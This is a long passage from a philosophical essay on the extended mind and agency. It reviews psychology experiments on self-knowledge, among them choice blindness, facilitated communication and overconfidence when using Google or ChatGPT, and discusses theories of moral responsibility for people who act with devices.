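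Part of this can be answered. Velleman likewise thinks that a person's self-image is not first-personal in itself, and compares it to a photograph with "This is me" written on the back. On the ship, the way the crew use the model serves the same purpose as the inscription. Their instruments move only this model, and its position determines the orders they receive. A coastguard's screen might show the same ship in the same place, but the crew would not steer by it. J. Johnson, Baker's amnesiac millionaire, is like someone looking at that screen, so the ship is better off than he is in that respect.

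Still, the ship cannot wonder whether its picture is right, or want to be the kind of ship that arrives on time. Ismael says that such abilities could be added, since our own maps include our beliefs and feelings as well as our location. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has tried to explain in detail how this might work. He holds that there are no selves, only the experience of being one, which arises when a system uses a self-model without recognizing it as a model. As Baker explains his view, someone who thinks "I am hungry" is aware of the hunger but not of the model. When she thinks "I believe that I am hungry", her brain adds a second representation, of her as the one having the thought, and builds it into the first. She can recognize this second one as a representation.

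Baker calls this by far the most comprehensive theory of its kind that she knows, but she rejects its conclusion that the word "I" refers only to something in the model and that no real subject exists. She seems right about the word, since a captain who points to the model on the map and says "We are here" is talking about the ship. But this counts only against Metzinger's conclusion, and someone could still accept his account of how the thoughts arise and say that the subject is the whole system that the model represents. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, a review of Baker's book, Flanagan (2015) objects that she leaves too little room for positions like this. He and many others hold that first-person experiences are both real and a product of natural selection.

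Baker's reply therefore works against the ship as Ismael first describes it, but it no longer depends on the ship being a collection. It requires a certain kind of thought, however many parts the thinker has, so a coalition that could have such thoughts would pass the test. Otto has them, so to exclude the system he forms with his notebook, Baker again needs her claim that persons do not extend beyond their bodies.

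The test also seems too demanding for the question she asked. If Otto can say that he is going to the museum, he knows what he is doing, even if he has no thoughts about his own thoughts. He needs to be able to think about his thoughts when someone asks whether he *ought* to be going there, because then he has to consider the plan as his own and be ready to give it up.

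## Experiments on how well people and tool users know their own actions

Baker says that persons, unlike grab bags of tools, understand what they are doing. Most philosophers in this dispute assume that Inga, with only her memory, knows where she is going and why, and then ask whether Otto matches her. Psychologists have tested people who, like Inga, use no external aid, and found that they can be wrong about their own choices. They have also asked people who worked with a partner, a search engine, an AI assistant or a cursor that responds to brain signals how much of the result was their own.

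### Defending choices one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

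Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raises the figure to no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better than people with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped photographs equally emotional, detailed and certain. Some reasons fitted only the substituted face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the substituted photograph. Other reasons fitted only the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that he had liked her smile.

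Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness and say they cannot tell from their experiment what causes it. They mention a radical reading, on which people ordinarily make up their reasons, since the made-up ones sound just like the rest. This would support the claim that people piece together their accounts of their actions afterwards. But the inference is weak, because made-up reasons could sound just like real ones even if people ordinarily gave their real reasons.

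Each swap also came after the choice, and nothing in the experiment suggests that people were wrong about which face they were pointing at while they pointed. Suppose Anscombe's shopper has his bags switched at the till and later explains why he bought the fish, which he never chose. He is wrong about what he bought, but he knew what he was buying when he bought it. Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence about practical knowledge than about people's memory of their choices and their grasp of their reasons. Even as evidence about reasons, it concerns a special case, because a person may prefer one face to another for no particular reason. Anscombe accepts that as an answer to "Why?", but an experimenter who asks for reasons encourages people to find some.

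Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, out of politeness or because they doubted their own memory. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in two computer experiments. Each participant chose one picture from each of thirty pairs, and for eight pairs the screen later showed the rejected picture as if it were the chosen one. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

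| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Swaps that people mentioned at once | 56% | 60% |
| Unmentioned swaps that they picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

Ten people in the experiment with colour photographs never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. A person who knowingly plays along like this is not ignorant of her own action.

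Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not mention, but the rate differs greatly between the two kinds of picture. For faces, which are closest to the 2005 experiment, it is only 29%, and a few of those may be lucky guesses, because participants also picked out about 9% of the pairs that nobody had swapped. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so people may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which pair it was. Participants' pupils widened at swapped faces, even ones they neither mentioned nor picked out later, but this shows only that their brains registered something unexpected. An earlier study had found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reply that everyone who answered the question after the experiment with faces said they had noticed the changes. However, only 11 of 20 had said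 so before the researchers explained the trick.

The researchers also concede that their results may not fully apply to the card trick. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen might suspect a software fault or a slip of the finger, but people do not expect a photograph to change as it is handed across a table. So choice blindness probably occurs, but less often than the 2005 figures suggest, and mostly when little depends on the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. In another, adults caught almost every change to their answers about whether they had broken rules, for instance by cheating in an exam.

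Some researchers have reported that people come to prefer the option they wrongly believe they chose. This is what we would expect if, as Velleman thinks, people tend to act in ways that fit the stories they tell about themselves. But Grassi and colleagues suspect that many of these people had changed their minds, and that others had forgotten what they chose.

### Split-brain patients

Stranger cases come from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the best-known case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (1978) tested a patient known as P.S. Each half of the brain receives what lies on the opposite side of the visual field, so they could show a chicken's claw to his left half, which controlled his speech, and at the same time a snowy scene to his right half. He then chose related pictures from a set in full view, pointing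 to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He did not mention the snow, which had presumably guided his left hand.

Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that explains a person's behaviour even without information about its causes. P.S. seems to have known about the shovel by seeing what his hand did, just as Anscombe's detective knows about the shopping by observation. P.S.'s explanation was fluent and, as far as anyone could tell, sincere, so neither quality guarantees that a speaker knows why he acted.

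Researchers still disagree about how to describe such patients. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two of them. Both could report, in speech or with either hand, whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in view, but they could not compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides a patient's perception but leaves a single conscious agent. Critics answered that the halves of the brain may still exchange simple information through deeper pathways, or that one half may pick up cues from movements that the other half controls. The evidence for all these views comes from a handful of people, most of whom had epilepsy for years before the operation.

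If Pinto is right, P.S. was one agent who lacked a piece of information and filled the gap with a sensible guess. On the older view, two agents may have shared his body, and the one who could speak was explaining what the other had done. Neither view implies that an agent had all the relevant information in one place and made up a story anyway, which is what one would have to show about Inga.

### Whether ordinary people fail Baker's standard

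Baker's account allows agents to be wrong sometimes about what they are doing or why, as all agents are. She describes the first-person perspective as an ability, and people can keep an ability despite occasional failures, just as a fluent speaker sometimes stumbles over a word. A man who has praised the dark hair of a woman he didn't choose can understand the trick when someone explains it, withdraw his reason, and wonder why he gave it. Doing so takes the capacity to think about his own thoughts that Baker requires.

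The experiments count more strongly against a different assumption, that people have special access to their reasons that makes error impossible. Baker argued that a woman who complains of heartburn cannot be wrong about whose ailment it is. Choice blindness does not contradict this, since the participants never doubted who had chosen. They were wrong about what they had chosen and why, but an agent can make such mistakes and still be an agent.

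But Otto can use this defence too. If Inga still counts as knowing her own mind even though she sometimes invents a reason, one lapse on the way to the museum can't disqualify the system that Otto forms with his notebook. His illness does make him lapse far more often than she does. A critic who relies on errors must therefore show that people who think with tools or partners make more or worse errors than people who think alone.

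### Crediting one's own answers to someone else

The clearest errors about a shared action come from facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of someone who cannot speak while that person types. The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised the technique for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions, and helpers reported that clients who had never said a word were typing whole sentences. Controlled tests soon showed that the helpers were writing the messages. In one test, researchers played different questions to helper and client through headphones, and the typed answers matched the questions the helpers had heard. Hundreds of helpers nevertheless believed that their clients were the writers, and it is unlikely that so many were lying.

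Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), ran five experiments to find out how someone could compose a message and mistake it for another person's. They first asked 64 students, working alone, to answer yes-or-no questions *at random*, including easy ones such as whether a triangle has three sides. The students got 82% of the easy questions right, compared with 54% of the hard ones, so their knowledge still influenced their answers. In another experiment, the researchers offered some of 60 students a chance to win $50 for the most random answers. The offer did not make their answers more random, but it did affect how many they believed they had got right. Those who could win the prize thought they had got 52% right, when the true figure was 64%.

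The third experiment added a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Each of 19 students put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and the partner rested two fingers on top. The student had to sense from tiny movements which key the partner wanted, and press it. The students believed the partner could hear the questions, but the partner's headphones played only question numbers and prompts to answer, so any knowledge in the answers had to come from the students. The students got 87% of the easy questions right, yet on average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence over the answers. Every student credited the partner with some influence, and six credited the partner with more than half.

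How much credit the students gave the partner depended on what they believed about the technique. In the fourth experiment, with 66 students, those who had watched a film praising facilitated communication gave the partner 41% of the influence, compared with 24% among those who had watched a film debunking it. The first group were also more inclined to say they had felt the partner's finger move just before they answered, yet both groups answered the easy questions about equally well. In the fifth experiment, 39 students did not touch the partner and only tried to empathize. They still gave the partner 32%, compared with 43% among 31 students whose partners rested fingers on theirs, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

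Wegner and colleagues think that people know they are the ones acting only by inferring it from clues, such as what they were thinking beforehand and whether someone else could have been responsible. If this were true of action in general, Anscombe would be wrong to say that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves, but the experiments don't show that it is. The students surely knew without observation that they were pressing keys, but many failed to recognize how far the answers came from their own knowledge. They resemble the man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that he is making a noise. By Anscombe's test, such a student intentionally presses the key but does not intentionally supply the answer.

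Some of the credit the students gave their partners was also reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Someone who believes that her partner has heard the question, and that muscles can reveal what people are thinking, should allow for some influence. The experimenter told even the students who had seen the debunking film that the technique might work with people who have no disability. In the third experiment, 13 of the 19 students gave themselves most of the credit. Being misinformed about their partners distorted the students' view of their own share.

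The results are more damaging to Tomczyk's argument, which relies on the agent's experience of being the source of an action. The students' sense of being the source varied with the film they had watched, although their contribution stayed much the same. They also felt that they were acting jointly with a partner who was contributing nothing. A feeling of acting together is therefore poor evidence that two people, or a person and a device, form a single system.

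### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit themselves with something they looked up. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. According to The Psychologist, participants in the first experiment answered ten general-knowledge questions either alone or with Google, then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I have a better memory than most people". These ratings measure cognitive self-esteem, which Flanagin and Lew (2023) divide into confidence in one's thinking, in one's memory, and in finding information within a partnership, like John Wooden's with his wife, where each member remembers different things.

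Ward found that people who had just used Google felt they were better at thinking and remembering, as well as at finding things out. They also wrongly predicted that they would know more in a future test without the internet. Ward's explanation is that an online search is fast and demands little attention, so it often delivers the answer before people have searched their memories long enough to discover that they don't know it.

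Whether all of this is a mistake depends on the extended mind thesis. If a search engine were part of a woman's memory, which even Clark doubts, she could truthfully say after ten successful searches that her memory was excellent. The prediction, however, is wrong whether or not the thesis is true, because it concerns what she will know without the search engine. If she and the search engine do form one system, that system has a poor grasp of which part does what, which would handicap a rational agent who had to plan for a day without a connection.

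Otto, as Clark and Chalmers describe him, does not seem prone to this error. He carries the notebook everywhere because he knows he would forget things without it. A tool that makes up for an obvious weakness may leave its user with a more accurate view of himself than a tool that hides a weakness.

People also overestimate their own understanding when no device is involved. *Too humble for words*, a paper about how much people rely on what others tell them, cites studies in which people rated their ability to explain natural phenomena more highly when they heard that experts understood them. It also reports that people think they understand psychiatric disorders better if they believe that society understands those disorders. Nobody would conclude that the experts are part of these people. So when a user treats information from Google as her own knowledge, that isn't evidence that Google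 has become part of her.

In two experiments, *Mind or Machine?* found that people who got online information from a digital agent did not think more highly of their own abilities afterwards, unlike people who used a search engine. A humanized agent could even leave them with a lower opinion of themselves than if they had thought alone. An agent that answers like a person may remind users that the answer came from elsewhere.

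Ward's findings need independent replication, because related research has had mixed success. In 2018 a large project that repeated social science experiments failed to reproduce a 2011 result by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, which had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. That experiment used a different measure from Ward's, so the failure to reproduce its result does not refute Ward's findings.

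### Judging one's score with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can do much more of the work than a search engine, which makes it harder for users to judge what they have achieved. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test, with a ChatGPT window beside each. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved. The researchers repeated this with new participants in a second study, adding a group who worked without AI and promising everyone a small payment for an accurate estimate.

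| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The first study had no comparison group, so the researchers used results from 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in earlier research. By that comparison, ChatGPT users were more overconfident. The second study did not find this difference. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of their scores by 3.5, so their overconfidence stayed about the same. ChatGPT also made no difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ChatGPT users averaged 0.62 and the others 0.61.

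The paper's title is therefore accurate, since the AI users performed better but judged their own performance no more accurately. The headline of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is inaccurate, because people without AI overestimated their performance just as much. The results don't support critics of extended agents who hoped to find that coupled systems know themselves less well than people on their own, or defenders who hoped to find that they know themselves better.

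In the first study, users guessed on average that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. They also guessed, correctly on average, that they and ChatGPT together had done slightly worse than ChatGPT would have done alone. Most of their error about the joint result could therefore come from overestimating ChatGPT. The figures fit two descriptions of this error equally well. A defender of the extended agent might call it a faulty self-model, in which a system overrates one of its own parts, while Baker could call it a person's mistaken opinion of a tool.

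Few participants seem to have thought of themselves and ChatGPT as a single team. When Fernandes and colleagues asked how they had used it, 59% described relying heavily on its answers, and about a fifth said they had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. Only 31 of the 246 described it as a partner, in phrases such as "we did this". On average, these participants believed they had solved 18.2 problems but had solved 13.1. Describing ChatGPT as a partner did not go with a more accurate estimate of their joint performance, although the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

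The study also found that people with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only about 0.2, but it gives some reason to doubt that knowing how a device works is enough to prevent such errors. Aalto University says that most users accepted ChatGPT's answers and rarely asked it more than once about a problem. This is close to the automatic trust that Clark and Chalmers required of Otto. Such trust might make a device part of someone's mind, but it can also keep that person from finding out how good the device is.

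These studies used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, which solved about two-thirds of the problems. Assistants have become much stronger since then, so someone who guesses today that she and her assistant got 17 out of 20 right might well underestimate their score. The size of the overestimate therefore can't be a lasting fact about people who use AI, but their difficulty in telling which answers are wrong may persist.

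*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no sign that AI makes self-assessment worse either. It divided 704 people into five groups, one without AI, and asked them to predict their scores on a final test of six questions. All five groups guessed slightly too low, by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary assistant. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. AI may still affect self-assessment, but with so many participants a large effect would probably have shown up.

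The question "how well did you do?" is ambiguous when someone had help. A user can be right about what she and her assistant can do together and wrong about what she can do alone, or the reverse. Fernandes and colleagues asked about the joint result, while Ward's participants also had to predict how they would do without help. Someone who relies on a device and knows herself well would be right about how she performs both with it and without it.

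### Moving a cursor by thought

People who use a keyboard can feel their fingers press the keys, but devices that respond directly to brain signals can work without any body movement. Researchers can therefore use these devices to separate what a person tries to do, what the device does, and what the person feels she has done.

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clenching the left or right hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a computer used it to identify which hand they were imagining. The researchers then delayed the cursor's response by up to 3.75 seconds, and for eight of the participants they also reversed its direction on half of the main trials. After each trial, participants reported, yes or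 no, whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

As one might expect, people felt less in control when the cursor did not do what the computer had decoded. But there was an exception. The computer often misread people's brain signals, and sometimes the interference happened to cancel the misreading. A trial might go like this:

1. An arrow tells a woman to move the cursor left, and she imagines clenching her left hand.
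2. The computer misreads her brain activity as "right".
3. The researchers have reversed the controls, so the cursor moves left.
4. She sees the cursor go where she wanted and says that she controlled it.

In such cases, people could feel strongly in control, and more so when the interference was greater. They seem to have judged their control largely by whether the cursor went the right way.

The cursor in such a trial is like Tomczyk's wheelchair, which goes the right way only by luck. Tomczyk denies that the user moved the chair, but this experiment suggests that she might well *feel* that she had. If feeling like the source of an action is a mark of agency, a lucky accident can produce that mark.

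The experiment also seems to count against Anscombe, since the participants found out what they were doing by watching a screen. But they had had only a few short training sessions, and the device gave them no other feedback. A beginner at the piano likewise listens for wrong notes that an expert would feel in her fingers. The participants did know without looking which hand they were imagining. Anscombe's critics could say that practical knowledge is only ever this kind of awareness of what one is trying to do. She would answer that the participants had not yet mastered moving a cursor in this way. The experiment included only 15 people, 13 of them men, and left out anyone who could not learn to control the cursor, so it provides little evidence about what years of practice might change.

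Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, taught people to control a robotic hand by a similar method. Poor control seemed to weaken their sense of agency, but the lack of bodily feedback did not. The better they controlled the hand, the more they felt that it belonged to them. This fits Clark's view that people incorporate tools through skilled use, at least as a claim about how incorporation feels.

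In 2022, Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man who was paralysed from the neck down and had electrodes implanted in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. A computer decoded the movements he intended and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce them. The researchers altered what he saw and felt so that it either matched or contradicted his intention. Activity in his motor cortex reflected these mismatches and whether he felt in control, and it affected how well the computer could decode his commands. So in his case, the processes behind the feeling of agency were linked to the signals that controlled the movement. This is some evidence against the view that people's sense of what they are doing always comes too late to affect what they do. However, the evidence comes from one person, and feeling in control is much simpler than giving an account of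 one's reasons.

### Who is answering the researchers' questions?

In all these experiments, a person answers a question about what happened, and the researchers check the answer. None of them tests whether a whole system of person and device understands anything. A defender of extended agents can still treat them as relevant by arguing that the person speaks for the system, as a spokesperson speaks for a court. On that view, when a woman wrongly predicts that she will do well without Google, the system has made a mistake about itself, whereas Baker would say that the woman has made a mistake about herself. Both would expect her to say the same thing, so her answers cannot show which of them is right.

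Researchers could test the pair more directly. Suppose an AI assistant kept a record of how often it and its user had been wrong about each kind of problem, and held back an answer when the risk of error was high. Researchers could secretly alter the record, as one might move the model ship on Ismael's map, and see whether the pair began to hold back different answers. If it did, the pair would be guiding its work by a representation of its own reliability. The user might not know about the record, and would then be surprised when an answer failed to appear. Ismael's account gives some reason to say that such a pair acts on a picture of itself. But if someone asked why the pair had held back an answer, the user could only say that she didn't know it had. The assistant might be able to print the reason, but Baker and her opponents already disagree about whether that would count as the pair's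 own answer.

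## Who is morally responsible when a person and a device act together

*Beyond the Skin Bag* (Hanson, 2009) defends a view on which a person and a device that act together are jointly responsible for what they do. On this view, if a doctor and an AI assistant together withhold an answer that a patient needed, they are jointly to blame.

### Hanson's case for joint responsibility

Hanson's main example is Eurotransplant, an organization that allocates donor organs among patients in several European countries. Its computers rank patients by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between countries. A ranking can decide whether a patient lives, and no doctor draws it up alone. Hanson reasons that whoever performs an act is responsible for it, and that when an act requires several participants, the agent is all of them together. So responsibility for the ranking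 belongs to a whole that includes the programmers, users, databases and machines. He calls this joint responsibility, and he doesn't claim that a computer is responsible by itself.

Hanson argues that people and a device can be morally responsible as a whole, against the objection that only the people know what they are doing and could do otherwise. He gives the case of two people who plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that responsibility requires awareness and freedom, and that only the two conspirators have them. But he thinks it also requires that the murder happen, and the car was needed for that. He concludes that the conspirators and the car are responsible as a whole. In the same way, when two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well, the credit belongs to the people and the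 rope together.

By this reasoning, though, the victim is responsible too, since the murder could not have happened without the victim running into the street. Hanson says in a note that we can ignore things that make little difference or are always present, such as gravity, but neither is true of the victim. He could exclude the victim for having no part in the plan, but then he would have to exclude the car as well.

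Critics also point out that nobody punishes computers. Hanson answers that courts decide whether a defendant is guilty before they consider a sentence, so punishment cannot be what makes someone responsible. That seems right. He adds that some penalties target a combination of person and thing. He thinks a court breaks up an offending relationship when it suspends a reckless driver's licence, as does a parent who takes away a toy that a child won't share. But we can explain these penalties more simply, as ways to protect other people and teach the offender a lesson. When a driver goes to prison for a fatal crash, someone else may still buy and use the car, which suggests that we punish only the driver.

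Hanson also claims that joint responsibility explains why people with more power have more responsibility. He imagines a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and eventually becomes President of the United States and can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, so he thinks the difference in her responsibility must come from the three systems she belongs to. But a simpler explanation is that people must take more care when they could do more harm. A man must be more careful carrying a baby downstairs than carrying a parcel, even though the baby is not part of the agent.

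The example also creates a problem for Hanson, who says that such systems stop existing when their task is done. If the woman hits a pedestrian, the system that did it no longer exists once she gets out of the car, so a court that tried her would not be trying the agent that hit the pedestrian. If Hanson replies that she is still responsible because she belonged to the system, then she alone is held responsible, and it is unclear what share of the responsibility the car had.

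Hanson's argument is more persuasive for machines that learn. He describes Tierra, a program in which the biologist Thomas Ray simulated evolution. It began with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions and went on to produce parasites, hosts that resisted them, and new parasites that overcame the resistance, none of which Ray could predict. If Eurotransplant's system learned in a similar way, Hanson thinks it would eventually become impossible to tell what the people and the computers had each contributed, and we could hold only the whole responsible. He answers the objection that this is just a practical difficulty by saying that we also blame a person without first working out how much of what she did came from her genes, her upbringing or a passing impulse.

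But a person can answer for herself as a whole, and Hanson's system may not be able to. Suppose a patient finds out that the ranking counted her waiting time from the wrong date. She will want an explanation, an apology and a correction. Eurotransplant's staff can give her these, or at least admit that they relied on a system nobody could check. They would still be the ones to do this if the error arose in a part of the program that nobody wrote. Hanson says that "responsibility" does not have its usual meaning in his theory. If it means only having helped to bring something about, his opponents can agree that the computers have it, but the patient still needs someone to answer her complaint.

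### Otto's crime

Responsibility is harder to assign when the device holds a person's memory of what he did. Swallow (2013), in *Sharing the blame*, imagines that Otto commits a crime he can remember only with his notebook. For example, he might steal a drawing from the museum, write down that he did it, and forget the theft by the next day.

Swallow assumes that punishing people because they deserve it is fair only if the person punished is the one who committed the crime. She holds that a person stays the same over time by having a connected life story. She compares Otto with Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and kills a friend. If the police arrested Leonard afterwards, no single life story would connect the decision, the killing and the arrest, so Swallow thinks nobody would deserve the punishment. She thinks Otto together with his notebook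 would deserve it, because the notebook connects the theft to the arrest. Swallow draws what she calls a "rather odd conclusion", that it would be fair to imprison Otto only if he could keep the notebook with him. She grants that some readers may take this as a reason to reject extended cognition.

The trouble seems to lie in her view of guilt, which has even stranger results. The police would probably take the notebook as evidence, which would split the culprit into two parts, neither of which deserved punishment. On her view, Otto could also escape guilt by burning the notebook. But a thief who took a drug to forget his crime would still be guilty, and burning a diary should not clear him either. Her view could also make an innocent person guilty. If a stranger wrote "I stole the drawing" in an innocent Otto's notebook, Otto might sincerely confess, and his life story would contain both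 the theft and the arrest, even though he had stolen nothing.

So the notebook can be evidence of who took the drawing, but it does not determine who did. The simplest answer is that Otto took it. If he used the notebook to plan the theft, a defender of the extended mind may say that part of his plan was in the notebook, but the plan was still his.

Memory matters more to whether punishing him now would be fair. The US Supreme Court separated the two questions in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the case of a man on death row who had suffered strokes and said he could no longer remember killing a police officer. The court ruled that a state may execute someone who has forgotten his crime, but not someone who cannot rationally understand why the state wants to execute him. By a similar standard, there is good reason to let Otto keep his notebook in prison, because without it he might wake each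 morning with no idea why he was there. The notebook could help him understand his punishment without being part of the person who deserves it. He would also have to recognize the theft as his own act, not just as something that someone called Otto had done.

### Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit asks what makes any agent fit to be held responsible for a choice, whether it is a person or a group. He gives three conditions:

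1. The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge which option is better.
3. It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ship, but the courts convicted nobody. The company seems to meet all three conditions for responsibility. It could choose whether to have a reliable way to make sure the doors were shut. It had the evidence it needed to judge the risk, since some of its captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge. And it had control, because it could have ordered the lights and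 changed its procedures. Pettit thinks that if we hold only individuals responsible in such cases, there may be a shortfall, in which a group does something terrible and no member is guilty enough to account for it. People could even organize themselves to take advantage of this.

Otto and his notebook leave no such shortfall in responsibility. When Otto copies the museum's address carelessly and keeps his friend waiting, he had a choice, could have checked the entry, and was in control. Once he has apologized, a larger agent made up of Otto and his notebook would have nothing left to apologize for. Pettit's conditions also give no reason to believe in this larger agent. Someone who already believes in it can say that it meets the conditions too, but it meets them because Otto does.

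A more capable device could cause harm for which nobody is fully responsible. Suppose a doctor follows a diagnostic program that has been reliable for years, and it misses a tumour for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The doctor was not careless, and perhaps neither the hospital nor the manufacturer was. By Pettit's conditions, the doctor and the program would be responsible together only if they weighed the evidence and controlled the decision together, and a doctor who merely passes on the program's answer does not do this. It seems more honest to call the missed tumour a misfortune than to blame someone for it. If the program keeps missing tumours, the hospital, which is a group of the kind Pettit describes, can be at fault for continuing to use it.

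Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, go further and ask whether a system without any human member could be responsible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had suggested that artificial agents can be accountable, as sources of good and evil, without being morally responsible, because they have no minds. Pellegrino and Garasic reply that if human knowledge arises from a system of brains, tools and surroundings, it could also arise from a system with no biological parts. That system would have a mind and could in principle be responsible. They present this only as a possibility that depends on the extended mind thesis and on some claims about collective intentions. But Pettit requires more than knowledge. A system that knew a great deal about transplants might still be unable to judge that a ranking was unfair, or to change it for that reason.

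### Devices that strengthen or weaken moral agency

Otto's case also shows that a device can affect whether someone meets Pettit's conditions. Without the notebook, he would not know he had made a promise to his friend, and it would be unfair to blame him for breaking it. Telakivi and colleagues examine this kind of effect. On their account, a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate about what to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on what they decide.

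Telakivi and colleagues begin with Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. When anxiety overwhelms him he bullies his teammates, although he tries hard not to and occasionally succeeds. His coach praises him when he succeeds and blames the disorder when he fails. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an anxiety attack, buzzes, and reminds him how to calm down. His behaviour improves. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he now deserves less credit for not bullying his teammates, because it takes him less effort.

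Whether Ilari deserves credit probably depends on what the credit is for. His coach used to praise him for an extraordinary effort that he no longer makes. But most people deserve no special praise for not hitting their teammates, and Ilari can now meet this ordinary standard as others do. Telakivi and colleagues similarly say that the watch relieves him of a burden that made common duties heroic.

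Ilari's case only concerns how to judge his actions. In six further cases, a device changes whether someone is a moral agent in some area of life. All are invented, though most of the technology exists.

| Person | Device | What it affects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | A shirt that improves her control of her impulses | Free choice | Gains agency |
| Riku | A helmet that recognizes other people's emotions | Moral deliberation | Gains agency |
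| Lisa | A pump that tracks her mood and releases chemicals to raise it | Motivation | Gains agency |
| Reko | An app that plans his days and drafts his messages | Free choice | Loses agency |
| Jari | A memory enhancer that begins to supply false memories | Moral deliberation | Loses agency |
| Sari | A device that makes difficult moral decisions for her | Motivation | Loses agency |

Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot choose freely when her emotions are strong, but with the shirt she can. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that she becomes a moral agent in situations where she was not one before. Reko, by contrast, starts using the app because he is busy, and it works so well that his decisions eventually come from the app rather than from him.

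To describe such people, Telakivi and colleagues borrow a distinction from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. An extended agent, written A[E], is a person A with an extender E inside the system. A collective agent, written A+E, is a pair of collaborators. A teammate who taps Ilari on the shoulder when he is getting worked up is collaborating with him, and could decide not to help. The watch can't decide anything, so Ilari and his watch are not a collective agent. But this doesn't show that the watch is part of an extended agent, since a hammer can't collaborate either.

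The same question arises about Mari. A woman who controls her impulses with medication is also a moral agent because of something she did not have before, yet nobody thinks the pills are part of the agent. We could say the same of Mari's shirt. Telakivi and colleagues recognize that a thing can support an agent's abilities without being part of the agent. They suggest starting from the abilities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever makes up those abilities as part of that agent. This would explain why it seems natural to say that Mari and her shirt form a moral agent, but that Reko is a moral agent whose app prevents him from acting as one.

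However, this makes a device part of a person when it works and an outside influence when it fails, and we don't treat the body this way. A damaged hippocampus may produce false memories, but it is still part of its owner's brain. Jari's enhancer worked well at first, and when it misfired he was still wearing it and trusted it as much as before. It would be odd if it had been part of him until that day and then became something outside him.

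Telakivi and colleagues say that whether a loss of agency excuses a device's users depends partly on whether they chose the device and knew the risks. That seems right for Reko, who could be at fault for continuing to use the app after he noticed what it was doing to him, much as a drunk driver is at fault for having drunk. They add that giving up such a device may be difficult, because people can become dependent on it and lose the skills it has replaced. Sari is less clearly excused. She has stopped caring about doing right, because the device's promptings don't feel like her own. If losing the motivation to act morally were enough to stop someone being a moral agent, anyone who became callous enough would escape blame.

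### Whether moral reasons can settle what is part of a person

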